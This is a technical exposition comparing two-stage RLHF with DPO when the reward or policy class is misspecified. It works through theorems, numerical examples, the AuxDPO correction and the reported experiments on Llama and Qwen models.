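*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* measures the error of the reward class by a mismatch $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. Some linear reward in the class must lie within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the true reward for every response. Theorem 6.1 bounds RLHF's plain gap by the terms for a correct reward class plus a constant:

$$G(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le D(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) + \tilde\Theta\big(\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}\big) + 2\epsilon_{\text{app}}.$$

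More comparisons shrink the middle term but not the last. In the example with C, D and E, the closest linear reward scores all three responses 0.5, so $\epsilon_{\text{app}} = 0.5$ and the last term is 1. The bound is then uninformative, because the plain gap can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The actual plain gap is 1/3.

The constant in Theorem 6.1 can also be too small. Suppose three other responses, H, J and K, have a single feature with values 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards 0.05, 0.05 and 1. A linear reward with weight 1 scores them 0, 0.1 and 1, so $\epsilon_{\text{app}} = 0.05$ and the theorem allows an extra error of 0.1. If the dataset compares only H with J, people choose each half the time, so the fitted weight goes to zero as the data grow, and RLHF returns the reference policy. If that policy is uniform and $\beta = 0.1$, its regularized value is about 0.52 below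 the optimum.

The proof wrongly reuses an estimation bound that assumes a correct reward class. That bound describes how fast the fitted reward approaches the linear reward that generated people's choices. Here a non-linear reward generated them, and the fitted reward need not approach the closest linear one. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the error of the fitted reward itself. If the policy class contains $\pi_{\hat r}$, RLHF's regularized gap is at most the largest error that $\hat r$ makes in any difference between two rewards. For H, J and K, this bound is 0.95 and the gap is 0.52.

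Theorem 6.2 gives DPO an alternative to the constant:

$$G(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le D(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) + \Theta\Big(\frac{\Lambda_P d_P}{\beta n}\Big) + \min\big\{2\epsilon_{\text{app}},\; O\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\,\|\,\pi^\star)\big)\big\}.$$

Here $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ is the best log-linear policy. The paper recommends a temperature of order $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the last term go to zero as the number of comparisons grows. It concludes that tuning the temperature can remove an error from DPO that remains in RLHF.

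It is unclear which case this theorem describes. The paper first assumes, as in Proposition 5, that the log-linear class contains the optimal policy $\pi^\star$. Then $\pi_{\theta^\star} = \pi^\star$, the KL divergence is zero, and there is nothing to tune. Later, in the discussion and the proof, the paper treats $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ as only an approximation to $\pi^\star$, because a non-linear reward does not guarantee a log-linear optimal policy. In that case both model classes are misspecified, so the theorem is not about reward misspecification alone.

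On the second reading, lowering $\beta$ may not remove the error either. By the identity in the first section, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\,\|\,\pi^\star)$ is the regularized gap of $\pi_{\theta^\star}$. As $\beta$ falls, $\pi^\star$ concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, while a log-linear policy with weights of length at most $B$ still gives every response some minimum probability. The KL divergence therefore grows roughly as $1/\beta$, although the paper assumes it stays bounded, and $\beta$ times the divergence approaches the plain gap of the log-linear policy. Raising $B$ lets the policy concentrate, but it also increases the constant hidden by $O(\cdot)$ in the proof, which is the number of responses times $e^{2B}$, or about 1.5 billion with three responses and $B = 10$.

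A low temperature also raises DPO's estimation error. With 100 policy features and $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons, the error is of order 0.01 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 1/\sqrt n = 0.01$. Lowering $\beta$ changes the objective too, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has almost disappeared.

### Is DPO robust to a wrong reward class?

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* attributes DPO's advantage to bypassing the reward function. Shi and colleagues offer a similar intuition, that the reward stage of RLHF can only lose information. DPO has no separate reward class that could be wrong, so in one sense it is immune to this kind of misspecification.

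A policy class that contains $\pi^\star$ has an implicit reward class $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ that contains $r^\star$ up to a shift. Proposition 5 therefore compares a reward class that lacks $r^\star$ with one that contains it, and the one that contains it does better. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as itself a misspecified estimator if $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ also lacks the true reward.

The three-response example shows how little the advantage has to do with skipping a stage. Add one feature that equals 1 for E and 0 for C and D, and use linear rewards and log-linear policies throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, the regularized values are:

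| Models that have the extra feature | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Policy and reward model | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Neither | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The first row reproduces the gap that Shi and colleagues found. Giving the reward model the same feature closes the gap. If the reward model alone had the feature, RLHF would do better than DPO.

DPO's implicit reward class also depends on the temperature $\beta$, unlike the reward class in RLHF. To put E one point below the other two, the reward model needs a weight of −1 on the extra feature, while the policy needs a weight of $-1/\beta$, or −10 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the policy's weights can't exceed 5 in size, the largest gap it can express at that temperature is 0.5, so its implicit reward class no longer contains the true reward. Lowering $\beta$, the remedy based on Theorem 6.2, therefore shrinks DPO's implicit reward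 class whenever the weights are limited.

Shi and colleagues observe that developers rarely use a reward model larger than the policy, and they treat $\mathcal{F}\subseteq\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, where the policy class is at least as rich as the reward class, as the practical case. The policy stage can then reproduce any fitted reward exactly, so RLHF's final policy is only as good as its reward model. A developer who trains a small scoring layer on frozen features and then fine-tunes every layer of the policy comes close to the example. But a policy of the same size as the reward model may be the weaker of the two, because the optimal policy can be harder to represent than the reward.

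Shi and colleagues also mention a reward model that is poor because the developer has few comparisons. Proposition 5 does not cover that case. DPO would have to learn from the same few comparisons, so its implicit reward could be just as poor.

A reward model large enough to express the true reward removes DPO's advantage, but enlarging the model without reaching that point can help or hurt. Take three responses with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, and let the policy class contain every distribution. If the reward class contains only constants, RLHF returns the reference policy, with a value of 1. Now add a single function that scores the responses 1, 1.5 and 0. Maximum likelihood selects this function because it correctly ranks the third response last and so predicts people's choices better than a constant does, with an average loss of 0.626 instead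 of 0.693. The resulting policy gives the second response 99% of the time, and the value falls to 0.90. DPO gets 1.89 in both cases because its policy class is unrestricted.

A larger model helps either method only if some reward function can explain people's choices. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the error caused by a limited class of scores, which a larger model can reduce, from a structural error that remains when DPO's model of preferences is wrong.

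## What happens when the policy class does not contain the best policy?

Now reverse the roles. The reward class contains the true reward $r^\star$, but the policy class lacks the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, so both methods have to settle for some other member of $\Pi$. For unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, Proposition 3 of Shi and colleagues gives

$$V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_{r^\star}(\pi),$$

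and the inequality is strict for some problems. The proof is short. A reward class that contains $r^\star$ lets the reward stage recover it up to a constant, just as when both classes are correct. The policy stage then maximizes the true regularized value over $\Pi$. DPO's policy also belongs to $\Pi$, so its value can't be higher.

RLHF and DPO measure closeness to $\pi^\star$ differently. RLHF returns the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, by the identity in the first section. DPO compares a policy's predicted preferences with people's actual preferences, pair by pair. Both measures are lowest at $\pi^\star$ if $\Pi$ contains it, but otherwise they can favour different policies.

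### A policy that must pick a side

Shi and colleagues prove the strict inequality with the responses C, D and E, whose true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and the features of E are again the midpoint of the other two. This time the reward model can express the true reward, while the policy must be log-linear in these features. A single number $s$ then describes the whole policy:

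$$\pi_s(C) = \frac{e^{s}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_s(D) = \frac{e^{-s}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_s(E) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + e^{s} + e^{-s}.$$

The constant $Z$ is smallest at $s = 0$, where the policy gives C and D equal probability, so E's probability is highest there, at one third. The policy can make E less likely only by making one of C and D more likely and the other less likely.

Under DPO's implicit reward, C scores $\beta s$ above E and D scores $\beta s$ below E. This is the linear reward of the previous section with $w = \beta s$, so the loss is again lowest at $w = 0$, and DPO returns the uniform reference policy at every temperature.

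RLHF knows the true reward, and its policy stage maximizes

$$V(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{Z} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The derivative is zero at $s = 0$ and wherever

$$\frac{\sinh s}{s\,(2+\cosh s)} = \beta.$$

The left side falls from 1/3 towards 0 as $s$ moves away from zero. At temperatures of 1/3 or more, the equation therefore has no other solution, the uniform policy is the best in the class, and the two methods agree. Below 1/3, RLHF gains by picking a side:

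| $\beta$ | DPO | RLHF | Optimal policy, outside the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.763 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.782 | 0.920 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.890 | 0.959 |

The figures are regularized values. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best $s$ is about 10 or −10, so RLHF almost always answers C or almost always answers D, and its value is 0.223 higher than DPO's.

The DPO loss ranks the two policies in the opposite order. On fresh comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the policy that favours C has an average loss of 0.918, against 0.693 for the uniform policy. The policy that favours C wrongly predicts that people prefer E to D. It also predicts that they choose C over D 88% of the time, when they actually choose each half the time. Neither mistake affects the policy's value, because it almost never produces D, but both add to the DPO loss in full. Shi and colleagues show that sampling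 new pairs during training does not always correct this.

### Both methods near the reference policy

Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate because its rewards are symmetric and DPO only fails to improve on the reference policy. To find out whether DPO could make the policy worse, they compared it with two-stage RLHF at a large temperature, which keeps the policy close to the reference.

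Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the reference policy and $u = \theta - \theta_0$ the change in parameters. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ at $\theta_0$, which gives the rate at which the log probability of $y$ changes with each parameter. The average of $g$ under the reference policy is zero because probabilities sum to one.

For RLHF, assume the reward stage has recovered $r^\star$. To first order, a move changes the expected reward by $u^\top\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,r^\star]$. The KL penalty has no first-order term, since it is lowest at the reference policy, and its second-order term is $\tfrac12 u^\top F u$, where $F = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g g^\top]$ is the Fisher information matrix. Together,

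$$V_{r^\star}(\pi_\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^\star] + u^\top\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,r^\star] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,u^\top F u.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u_{\text{RLHF}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,r^\star].$$

This is a natural-gradient step, a gradient step that measures distance by how much the policy's probabilities change rather than by how much the parameters change. The step size is $1/\beta$. (If $F$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces it.)

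For DPO, the implicit reward near the reference policy is $\beta\,g(y)^\top u$. The implicit reward class, which is a curved surface in general, becomes a flat one. Suppose people prefer the first response of a pair with probability $p$ and the implicit reward predicts $q$. The expected loss on that pair exceeds its minimum by

$$d(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

DPO minimizes the sum of these terms over all pairs, each weighted by the number $n_{yy'}$ of times the pair appears in the data. Gopalan and colleagues therefore describe DPO as a weighted projection of the true reward onto the implicit reward class. If the reward differences are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, and the projection becomes weighted least squares:

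$$u_{\text{DPO}} \approx \arg\min_u \sum_{y,y'} n_{yy'}\Big[\big(r^\star(y)-r^\star(y')\big) - \beta\,\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)^\top u\Big]^2.$$

RLHF's step solves a regression of the same form. If we replace $n_{yy'}$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')$, the sum equals twice the variance of $r^\star - \beta\,g^\top u$ under the reference policy, which $u_{\text{RLHF}}$ minimizes. The two methods therefore make the same small move if developers draw the pairs from the reference policy and the rewards differ too little for the curvature of the logistic function to matter, and different moves otherwise.

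### An example in which DPO makes the policy worse

Gopalan and colleagues use three responses, here called S, T and U, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, with an expected reward of 1, and the policy has one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta(S) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(T) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(U) = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

Raising $\theta$ moves probability from T to S. The implicit reward of S is $\beta\theta$ above that of U, and the implicit reward of T is $\beta\theta$ below it. No $\theta$ makes the implicit rewards match the true rewards, which are higher for both S and T than for U.

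Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between S and U. People prefer S with probability $\sigma(1)$, so DPO sets $\beta\theta = 1$, which gives $\theta = 0.1$ at $\beta = 10$. The probability of S rises from 0.333 to 0.367, and the probability of T, the best response, falls to 0.301. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. This policy class can make S more likely than U only by also making T less likely than U, and the data contain too few comparisons with T to prevent this.

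RLHF moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction. The value of $g$ is 1 for S, −1 for T and 0 for U, so $F = 2/3$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,r^\star] = (1-2)/3 = -1/3$. The natural-gradient step is $-0.5/\beta = -0.05$, which raises the expected reward to 1.017. Maximizing the regularized value exactly gives $\theta \approx -0.053$ and an expected reward of 1.018, so the natural-gradient step is a good approximation at this temperature.

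The same example at lower temperatures, with both methods solved exactly, gives larger gaps:

| $\beta$ | Method | $\theta$ | Expected reward | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | DPO, only S–U pairs | 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| 10 | RLHF | −0.053 | 1.018 | 1.009 |
| 1 | DPO, only S–U pairs | 1 | 0.845 | 0.579 |
| 1 | RLHF | −1.0 | 1.42 | 1.154 |
| 0.1 | DPO, only S–U pairs | 10 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
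| 0.1 | RLHF | −20 | 2.000 | 1.890 |

If RLHF uses the true reward and the policy class contains the reference policy, the learned policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. The reference policy has no penalty, so its regularized value equals its expected reward. The learned policy's regularized value is at least as high, and its expected reward is its regularized value plus its penalty. DPO has no such guarantee, because a lower DPO loss does not imply a higher regularized value.

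If the S–T and T–U pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when S–U pairs make up more than about 65% of the data. With equal numbers of all three pairs, as sampling from the uniform reference policy would produce, DPO gives $\theta \approx -0.043$ at $\beta = 10$, which is close to RLHF's answer. So the reversal requires a dataset that wasn't sampled from the reference policy, such as one reused from another model. DPO's failure on C, D and E doesn't require this imbalance, but it does require a low temperature.

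*Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) describes these failures as hard to anticipate because they depend on the training data. In the example, an ordinary check on held-out comparisons of S and U would miss the failure, because the DPO policy exactly matches the 73.1% rate at which people choose between them. Only comparisons that include T would reveal the problem.

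### What RLHF's advantage depends on

Proposition 3 assumes that RLHF has the true reward, but in practice the reward stage makes errors. The previous section showed that RLHF's loss is at most the largest error in any reward difference. This bound also holds for a restricted policy class if the loss is measured against the best policy in that class. For C, D and E at $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF therefore keeps some advantage over DPO if its reward model misjudges every reward difference by less than 0.223. RLHF might keep its advantage with larger errors too, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

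Unbalanced data make such accuracy harder to reach. Gopalan and colleagues simulated the S, T and U example with 50 comparisons of S with U and 5 of each other pair. An unrestricted reward model trained on that many real choices would estimate T's advantage over S with a standard error of about 0.8, while the true advantage is 1. Sampling noise alone would sometimes reverse the order of S and T and send RLHF in the wrong direction too. With unlimited data, the imbalance no longer affects RLHF, provided the data still include T, because a correct reward class can fit every pair at once. It still affects DPO because the policy class can't fit them all.

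RLHF's advantage also depends on the policy stage finding the maximum. For C, D and E, the derivative of $V$ and the natural-gradient step are both zero at $s = 0$, where training starts, because the gains from favouring C and from favouring D cancel. An optimizer that computed exact gradients would never leave the reference policy, and RLHF would do no better than DPO. But at temperatures below 1/3, this point is a minimum along $s$, so the sampling noise in reinforcement learning would probably push the policy off it. Gopalan and colleagues' approximation does not capture RLHF's advantage in this example because it describes only small moves.

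That approximation becomes exact as the temperature rises, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that its error stays below any chosen bound once the temperature is high enough. But the choice of method also matters less at high temperatures, because both policies approach the reference. In the S, T and U example, the gap in regularized value between RLHF and DPO is 0.074 at $\beta = 10$ and would be about 0.0075 at $\beta = 100$. The exact calculations in the table show that DPO still fails in this example at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and loses more value there, but we can do these calculations only because the policy has a single parameter.

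### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use their local analysis to design a correction to DPO. The formula for $u_{\text{RLHF}}$ depends on the reward only through $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,r^\star]$. Two rewards therefore lead RLHF to the same small move if their difference $\delta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,\delta] = 0.$$

The functions $\delta$ that satisfy this equation form a null space, which contains the parts of the reward that the policy can't act on. DPO still optimizes $\theta$ to fit them, and this distorts $\theta$.

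Their method, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response and fits $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, with $\delta$ confined to the null space:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\delta:\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\delta]=0}\; \sum_{y,y'} n_{yy'}\, d\big(p_{yy'}\,\|\,q_{yy'}\big), \qquad q_{yy'} = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y)+\delta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')-\delta(y')\big).$$

Near the reference policy, the implicit rewards and the null space together cover every possible reward function. The model is no longer misspecified, so it fits perfectly and the weights $n_{yy'}$ don't affect the answer, as long as the comparisons link all the responses.

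In the S, T and U example, the constraint requires $\delta(S) = \delta(T)$, so the auxiliary variables can't change the difference between S and T. They can raise S and T together relative to U, which the policy can't do. The true rewards split into $\delta = (1.5, 1.5, 0)$ and an implicit reward of $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$. AuxDPO returns $\theta = -0.5/\beta$, which equals the natural-gradient step.

Without the constraint, the method would fail because the auxiliary variables could explain all the comparisons without any change to the policy.

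Proposition 9 of the paper states the guarantee. With unlimited comparisons and a large enough temperature, AuxDPO recovers the parameters of the best policy in the class up to a small error. The guarantee covers the local solution, which can be far from RLHF's solution at ordinary temperatures. In the paper's simulation, the results for DPO match a temperature of 1:

| Data | Method | $\theta$ | Expected reward |
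|---|---|---|---|
| 50 S–U pairs, 5 of each other pair | DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 |
| 50 S–U pairs, 5 of each other pair | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 |
| 10 of each pair | DPO | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| 10 of each pair | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 |

AuxDPO gives the same result for both datasets, as the theory predicts. But exact RLHF at $\beta = 1$ would give $\theta \approx -1.0$ and an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves $\theta$ only half as far. Its regularized value is modestly lower, at 1.121 against 1.154 for exact RLHF. At $\beta = 0.1$, AuxDPO would stop at $\theta = -5$ instead of $-20$ but lose only about 0.009 in regularized value, because both policies answer T more than 99% of the time.

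### AuxDPO on language models

A language model has too many possible responses to give each one an auxiliary variable, so the practical version of AuxDPO uses two variables per comparison, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected. It also replaces the strict constraint with a penalty for leaving the null space.

This change weakens the link to the guarantee. A dataset of $n$ comparisons gives $2n$ gradient vectors, each with one entry per trainable parameter. The paper assumes far more parameters than comparisons, so these vectors are usually linearly independent. In that case, the only auxiliary variables that satisfy the dataset constraint are all zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the penalty to one small batch at a time, where the same problem arises. To avoid this trivial solution, they add a term that rewards non-zero auxiliary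 variables. The variables in their trained models may therefore act more like an adjustable margin for each pair than like the null-space component in the proof.

The experiments used three models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. One test set was MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions with ten options each, which the researchers turned into comparisons by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. The other was RewardBench 2, which contains pairs of better and worse responses. They trained each model either on 80% of the test collection, holding out the rest, or on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset. They counted a comparison as correct if the model gave the better response a higher score. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the untrained model, with DPO first and AuxDPO second:

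| Model | MMLU-Pro, same data | MMLU-Pro, UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, same data | RewardBench 2, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve cases. The paper also tested two variants of DPO. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP adds a penalty to keep the chosen response likely. AuxDPO generally beat these too, although IPO gained more for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback (14.6% against 12.5%).

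Gopalan and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 answer the MMLU-Pro questions itself. It got 25.4% right before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. This resembles the theory's prediction that DPO can leave a model worse than it started. However, UltraFeedback isn't designed to teach history, so a policy that fitted its preferences well could also lose accuracy there.

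If a restricted policy class causes DPO's losses, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. To test this, the researchers trained between 25% and 100% of the model's layers, only the last layer, or a small add-on to that layer, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO did much better than DPO in the most restricted settings, as the explanation predicts, and that the gains were larger after training on UltraFeedback than after training on data from the test collection. The theory doesn't predict the second result, because it compares policies on the prompts that produced the data.

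None of these comparisons includes two-stage RLHF. AuxDPO is meant to reach RLHF's solution without a separate reward model, but the experiments show only that it improves on DPO and related methods. They don't show how close it came to RLHF, or whether RLHF would have beaten DPO on these tasks. The accuracy measures also leave out the KL penalty, so a method could score higher simply by moving further from the reference policy. AuxDPO also uses more memory than DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it occupied about 82 GiB on most of the processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

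## Which method does better when both models are wrong?

Suppose the reward class lacks the true reward $r^\star$ and the policy class lacks the optimal policy $\pi^\star$. If the reward class equals the implicit reward class $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, the two methods still return the same policy, although Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which collects new pairs during training, can then beat both. If the classes differ, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues consider a reward class strictly inside $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ (Proposition 8) and one that strictly contains it (Proposition 9). In each case, they construct one problem in which RLHF has the higher regularized value and another in which DPO does. They don't cover classes that overlap only partly, which may often be the case for real models because reward models and policies score responses in different ways.

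The constructions reuse the responses C, D and E, whose true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the features of E are halfway between those of C and D. The temperature $\beta$ is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

### A reward class inside the implicit reward class

When $\mathcal{F}\subset\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, every reward that RLHF can learn is, up to a shift, the implicit reward of some policy in $\Pi$. The policy stage then reproduces the learned reward exactly, because $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy $\pi_{\hat r}$ for that reward. Both methods maximize the same likelihood, but RLHF searches only $\mathcal{F}$, while DPO searches all of $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. With unlimited data, DPO therefore always fits the comparisons at least as well as RLHF.

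Narrowing the search hurts when it excludes the functions that matter. Shi and colleagues pair linear rewards with a policy class that contains every distribution except $\pi^\star$. RLHF again returns the reference policy, while DPO can get arbitrarily close to $\pi^\star$. This class is artificial, and DPO has no exact solution in it, because the class always contains a better policy. A more natural class, in which the policy has the extra feature that marks E and the size of its weight is still limited to 5, gives nearly the same result. The limit puts the optimal policy outside the class. DPO sets the weight to −5 and reaches a regularized value of 0.958, compared with 0.667 for RLHF and 0.959 for the optimal policy.

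The opposite result occurs in an example where the policy is log-linear without the extra feature. The reward class contains only one function, which scores C at 0.1, D at −0.1 and E at 0, so RLHF has no reward to learn. Its policy answers C 67% of the time, E 24% and D 9%, for a value of 0.729. DPO searches the whole log-linear class and again returns the uniform policy, for a value of 0.667. RLHF wins by luck, because its fixed reward happens to favor C. If C had a true reward of 0 and E a true reward of 1, the same policy would have a value of 0.308.

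These constructions assume unlimited comparisons, so they leave out the usual reason for narrowing a search, which is to reduce sampling error. Suppose there are many prompts, each with a response A and a response B, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. The true advantage of A over B is $1+\delta$ on half the prompts and $1-\delta$ on the other half. The reward class allows only one advantage for all prompts. The policy class can fit each prompt separately, so it is correct, which isolates the effect of the narrower search. With 100 comparisons per prompt, DPO loses about 0.006 in regularized value to sampling error. RLHF pools all the prompts and has almost no sampling error, but it loses about $0.12\,\delta^2$ because the restriction is wrong. RLHF therefore does better if $\delta$ is below about 0.23. With 10,000 comparisons per prompt, that threshold drops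 to about 0.023. So a narrower search helps when the restriction is close enough to true, and it has to be closer when there is more data.

### A reward class that contains the implicit reward class

When $\mathcal{F}\supset\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, the reward stage fits the comparisons at least as well as DPO does, but the policy class may not contain the optimal policy for the fitted reward. In that case, the policy stage can at most find the best policy in the class for that reward.

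Shi and colleagues use the log-linear policy class and form the reward class by adding one function to $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. The added function assigns 2 to C and D and 0 to E, twice the true reward. Maximum likelihood selects it because it predicts people's choices better than any function in $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy stage as halving the temperature, so RLHF favors one side slightly too strongly. It still gets 0.890, compared with 0.667 for DPO.

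To reverse the result, the paper keeps the same extra function but restricts the policy to $s \ge 10$, where $s$ again measures how strongly the policy favours C over D. DPO stops at the boundary, $s = 10$, which is almost exactly the best value. RLHF goes to $s \approx 20$ because its reward is too large. The paper describes this as overfitting by a more expressive reward class, but it isn't overfitting in the usual sense, since the data are unlimited. DPO's advantage is also only about 0.000005. The construction needs a reward class that contains twice the true reward but not the true reward itself, which is impossible for a class of ordinary linear rewards.

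The table lists the four constructions, using the more natural version of the first. The loss is averaged over fresh comparisons from the reference policy, and lower is better.

| Larger class | Construction | RLHF: loss | RLHF: value | DPO: loss | DPO: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Linear rewards; policy has a limited extra feature | 0.637 + 0.056 = 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.637 | 0.958 |
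| Policy | One fixed reward; log-linear policy | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| Reward | Doubled reward added; log-linear policy | 0.674 | 0.890 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| Reward | Doubled reward added; policy with $s \ge 10$ | 0.674 | 0.890139 | 0.918 | 0.890143 |

### Does the better reward win?

Shi and colleagues draw the cases together with one observation. RLHF returns the best policy in $\Pi$ for the reward it learned, by definition. DPO does the same for its implicit reward, by the identity used earlier for equal classes. Formally,

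$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_{\hat r_{\text{RLHF}}}(\pi), \qquad \pi_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_{\hat r_{\text{DPO}}}(\pi).$$

The two methods share a policy class and an objective, so any difference between their policies must come from the rewards. Shi and colleagues conclude that learning the reward better leads to higher value.

That conclusion depends on what "better" means. If the better reward is the one that leads to the higher value, the conclusion is true by definition. If it is the one that predicts people's choices better, the paper's own constructions are counterexamples, because in the second and fourth rows of the table the method with the lower loss has the lower value.

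### The loss that matters for the policy

Shi and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they derive the squared-error loss described earlier for C, D and E. Assume that $\Pi$ contains $\pi_{\hat r}$, and write $\Delta r = r(y) - r(y')$ for a difference between two rewards. The value of the final policy is

$$V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\hat r}) = \beta\log Z_{\hat r} + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\hat r}}\big[r^\star(y) - \hat r(y)\big].$$

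Differentiate with respect to the parameters of $\hat r$. The gradient of $\beta\log Z_{\hat r}$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}[\nabla\hat r]$, which cancels the gradient of $-\hat r$ inside the expectation. What remains is the effect of the shift in the policy's probabilities, and since $\nabla\log\pi_{\hat r} = (\nabla\hat r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}[\nabla\hat r])/\beta$, this is a covariance between $\nabla\hat r$ and $r^\star - \hat r$, divided by $\beta$. A covariance is half the average product of differences over independent pairs, so

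$$\nabla V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\hat r}) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\hat r}}\big[(\Delta r^\star - \Delta\hat r)\,\nabla\Delta\hat r\big].$$

(The appendix drops the factor $1/\beta$, which doesn't affect the direction.) Raising the value therefore means reducing the squared error $(\Delta r^\star - \Delta\hat r)^2$ on pairs from the final policy.

Maximum likelihood follows a different gradient. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the pairs that people compared, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

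$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r^\star) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r))\,\nabla\Delta\hat r\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[m\,(\Delta r^\star - \Delta\hat r)\,\nabla\Delta\hat r\big],$$

where $m$ is the average slope of the logistic function between $\Delta\hat r$ and $\Delta r^\star$. Both gradients push each reward difference towards its true value, but with different weights. Maximum likelihood weights a pair by how often people compared it, not by how often the final policy will produce it. It also multiplies by the slope $m$, which is 0.25 near a difference of 0 and about 0.0066 near a difference of 5. A small error in a large reward difference thus counts about 38 times less than the same error between two equally good responses.

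The squared error on the final policy's own pairs shows which way to adjust a reward, but it can't rank two rewards that are far from the truth. A policy that always gives the same bad answer produces only identical pairs, on which the error is zero. The exact shortfall from the optimal policy, for any policy $\pi$ with implicit reward $\hat r_\pi$ and error $e = \hat r_\pi - r^\star$, is

$$V_{r^\star}(\pi^\star) - V_{r^\star}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e] + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-e/\beta}\big].$$

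When the errors are small compared with $\beta$, this reduces to the variance formula from the sample-size comparison. When they are large, a good response that the policy almost never gives can make the second term large.

Part of the mismatch can be fixed without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a misspecified reward model fitted to the starting model's responses can lead RLHF to a suboptimal policy even with unlimited data. They periodically refit the reward model during training and weight each comparison's loss by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the starting model. This corrects the pair frequencies but leaves the slope factor in place. They report better results than standard RLHF and DPO on a summarization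 task and a chatbot task. The method would not help with C, D and E, because the first linear reward there is constant, so the policy doesn't move and every weight stays at 1.

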